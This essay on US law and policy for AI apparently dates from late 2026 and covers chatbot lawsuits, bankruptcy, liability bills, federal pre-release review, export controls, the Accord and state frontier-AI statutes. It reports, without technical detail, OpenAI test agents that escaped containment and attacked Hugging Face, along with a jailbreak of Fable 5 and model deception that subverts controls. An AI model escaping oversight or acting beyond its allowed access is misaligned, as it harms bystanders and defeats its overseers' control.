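An important ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the suit. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The court in the mushroom case drew a similar line between software and books. Conway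 also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, and she let claims proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

The ruling gave some support to the view that courts can adapt old law. But it only allowed the case to continue, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with several similar ones. The families avoided a trial, but no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

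OpenAI has faced similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued the company over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him to it. OpenAI denied that its product caused his death and argued that Adam had misused it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in an interview that the company had been responsive to his concerns. He conceded that perfection was "impossible" but called the death avoidable (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, Bloomberg, 2025; also carried by Insurance Journal). Under design-defect law, a jury would have to decide much the same question of whether the death was avoidable.

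State governments have since become plaintiffs. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, counted ten claims in a complaint of more than 80 pages, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida seeks damages as well as penalties.

Bonta's own suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a different sort of harm. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents working together for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He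 calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Product liability would fit these facts badly. OpenAI had not sold or released the experimental models, and Hugging Face was attacked as a bystander, not a customer. Negligence fits better, but many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Bonta instead relies on California's unfair competition statute and public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. These claims let him seek penalties and a court order to remove the danger. He does not ask for damages, so Hugging Face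 would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes the lawsuits from families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

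A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral are paid first from that collateral. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy itself and certain debts such as recent wages and taxes. Most injury claims are general unsecured debts, like unpaid suppliers' bills, and share whatever remains in proportion to their size. Congress gave priority to claims for injuries caused by drunk drivers but not by defective products. Insurance or a solvent co-defendant can cover some of what the company doesn't pay.

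Character.AI owed more than $50 million when it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and had a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale of all or substantially all of its assets. If it owed exactly $50 million and had only the opening bid to distribute, creditors would recover an average of 40 cents on the dollar. A higher bid would raise the average, but unsecured creditors would still get less than the average unless everyone was paid in full, because other creditors are paid first. Even if courts develop good liability rules, victims may therefore not be fully compensated unless companies have to carry insurance or set money aside.

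### What Congress might change

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. Companies that deploy a system could also be liable, for instance if they substantially changed it. States could keep stronger protections. Congress has not passed the bill.

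Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her RISE Act would shield developers from certain suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish specified information about how the systems work. Like Scherer, she would protect companies that meet a condition, but her condition is disclosure, which is easier to check than safety. Congress has not passed this bill either.

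The Hugging Face attack led Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, to introduce a narrower bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, Graham reported on 1 October 2026 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The main federal hacking statute covers intentional access to a computer without permission, and a company whose test agents escape can say it did not intend the access. Supporters argued at a Senate hearing that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House. A House Democrat has also circulated a draft to make it easier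 to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft included a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty might prevent some injuries, but it would not itself compensate anyone. If the final wording also displaced state liability claims, injured people could end up worse off than they are now. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action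 in 2026 but reported disputes over how far it should go.

Opponents of new liability can still argue, as the American Action Forum does, that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people and may deter useful products. Small developers would probably be deterred most, since they can't absorb a large verdict. The argument is weaker against a statute that only declares AI systems to be products. Such a statute would settle the question *Garcia* left open, so each plaintiff would not have to argue it again, but courts would still decide case by case what makes a system defective. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

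## Who oversees the largest AI developers

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council advised adapting existing rules to AI. This approach works poorly for a general-purpose model, which may draft a contract, explain a rash and search a bank's software for weaknesses. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate a diagnostic tool built on the model, and NHTSA can regulate a car that uses it, but neither is responsible for the model itself. Some of the danger also arises while the developer is still training and testing the model, before any product exists. No federal agency was responsible for inspecting the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026.

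Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Presidents have used powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and several states have written their own laws.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to give the government information if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to do that many. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry.

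Such a company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under the Act, wilful refusal could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order did not give the government power to stop a release, even if the test results were alarming.

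In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the largest AI developers to file quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Access before release

Interest in federal review returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump signed an order on the subject on 2 June.

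The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* singles out models by their ability to attack computer systems, regardless of how much computing power went into them. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The law firm King & Spalding instead counts the 30 days back from public release, which may come after the release to partners.

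A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The arrangement has only a limited resemblance to Biden's, because Biden required companies to report test results, while Trump invited them to let the government run its own tests. PPC Land nonetheless described it as closely mirroring Biden's.

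NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that testing what a model can do is a better guide to danger than counting the operations used to train it, since developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power. It calls the benchmark the scaffolding for a mandatory system that Trump declined to build. But a company can calculate its operations before training starts, while it has to ask the government to check its model against a classified test. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested a compromise in which officials would publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep the tests secret.

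Officials have kept much more than the tests secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* on the legal site Lawfare.

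### The export-control letter

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

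Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the Act's power over emerging technologies this way.

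The stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported a different reason, which the company had heard from officials. The government believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If the jailbreak was the main worry, a rule based on nationality was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could use the same method.

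The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law covers sending a technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the United States. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has written that potential access alone is not a release.

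The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer a program from its machine-readable form, yet the regulations exclude that form from the rule on releases to foreigners. The Commerce Department might have had a stronger case if it had put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025, under Trump, it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category that would have covered model weights.

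On 26 June Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 four days later, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported its worldwide return on 1 July. The company Legion Legaltech had challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. Since the models are back, a judge may find the case moot, and the government could then still use the power without a court having ruled on it.

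### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that "no single step" does. His best evidence is that, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to favour a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a model.

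The government says that the order is voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to a specific danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee in July that the decision to impose them rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that a letter to one company needed no sign-off from other departments. On this view, developers remain free to release a model unless the government has a reason to intervene. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

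Kessler weakened the distinction under questioning. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread when its developer departs from the path set out in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). That gives companies good reason to treat the voluntary path as compulsory. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

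"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of June and July, though it suggests more order than there was. An ordinary licence has published conditions, and its holder can appeal if the agency withdraws it. Anthropic seems to have obtained approval and lost it three days later, for reasons that were not spelled out in the letter. An article in Just Security argued that a president can't create mandatory preclearance by order unless a statute authorizes it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. To get that protection, however, a company would have to be willing to sue the government that reviews its next model.

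Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Both objections concern the method, and a statute with public criteria and a right of appeal would answer them.

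### The Accord and the Federal Trade Commission

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", often called the Accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to assess the same controls, and a committee of independent directors is to receive the reports.

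The first deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. The companies set their own standards and choose their own auditors, and the Accord has no penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor with access to a company's internal test records could still learn more than any federal agency is now entitled to know.

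Breaking a public promise can also violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a 1914 law that prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices in nearly every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh. A company that advertised independent audits and never hired an auditor would risk a deception case. The wording "will aim" would make such a case harder to win.

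The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

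If a company ignores such a demand, the commission can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The commission has less power to punish the underlying conduct. For a first violation of Section 5, it usually obtains an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company breaks that order. The statute also applies much more readily to a misleading safety claim made to paying customers than to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

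### What three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations used to train a model. It places the heaviest duties on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

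New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar model. The trade publication The Paypers summarised the RAISE Act in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster summarised SB 315 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
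| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Both states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and New York allows up to $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter anyone. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more.

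California's definition of an incident limits what developers must report to the state. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report a similar attack could depend on whether the agents had deceived the company and how much the catastrophic risk had risen.

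SB 53 does not let California stop a release either. It mainly makes a company publish its safety plan, so that employees, journalists and the attorney general can compare the plan with what the company does. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside auditor by law. The Accord also brings in an outside auditor, but without a legal duty.

### Can Washington displace these laws?

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, and senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Opponents argued that a pause would endanger children online, as K-12 Dive reported. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which made it hard to defend even for senators who dislike a patchwork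 of state laws.

Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

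He needed the bill because an executive order can't displace state law by itself. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives priority over state law to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not to executive orders, which only direct the president's own agencies. An agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress gave the agency power to make it. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president could not impose that duty without Congress.

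The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law violates existing federal law. One possible argument is that California is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law even though almost all the pigs it affected were raised in other states. Another argument is that forcing a company to publish its safety plans violates the First Amendment. This may be more promising, since a federal appeals court relied on the First Amendment in 2024 to block parts of a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies.

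The Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's statute concerns discrimination by algorithms in consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending. A ruling against the statute would not necessarily affect SB 53, which has a different purpose and imposes different duties.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. A time limit would give Congress a reason to return to the subject, but companies would not know which rules would apply after it expired.

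Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. A deal would probably have to give Democrats enforceable safety duties and Trump some preemption of state laws, an exchange negotiators have already struggled over.

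### One national rule or several state ones

The best argument for a national rule is that people in every state are exposed to the same frontier models. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the victims may live in Ohio, where nobody can vote for the California legislators who wrote the safety rules. The federal government also has classified intelligence and expert hackers for testing models that no state can match, and only the federal government can negotiate with foreign governments for the whole country.

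The cost of complying with several laws is a weaker argument when the companies are this large. A developer that discovers an incident on a Monday can meet both New York's and California's deadlines by sending its report to both states by Thursday. The burden would be serious if two states made incompatible demands, such as if one required a company to publish what another required it to keep secret. SB 53 reduces that risk by letting developers make redactions in what they publish to protect national security or comply with other laws. California can also accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal standards are at least as strict.

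States also have a strong argument because they have acted and Congress has not. Biden's reporting duty ended with one presidential signature, and Trump's framework could end the same way, while SB 53 stays in force unless California repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. States can also try different methods. If the Illinois audits find problems that companies' own reports missed, Congress will have evidence for a national audit requirement. If the audits prove to be expensive paperwork, Congress can leave them out of a national law.

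A federal statute could combine the two by setting a national process for testing dangerous models and, where necessary, blocking their release, while letting states require more disclosure. Developers would still face several sets of paperwork, but the public would keep the state laws at least until federal ones had proved as good.
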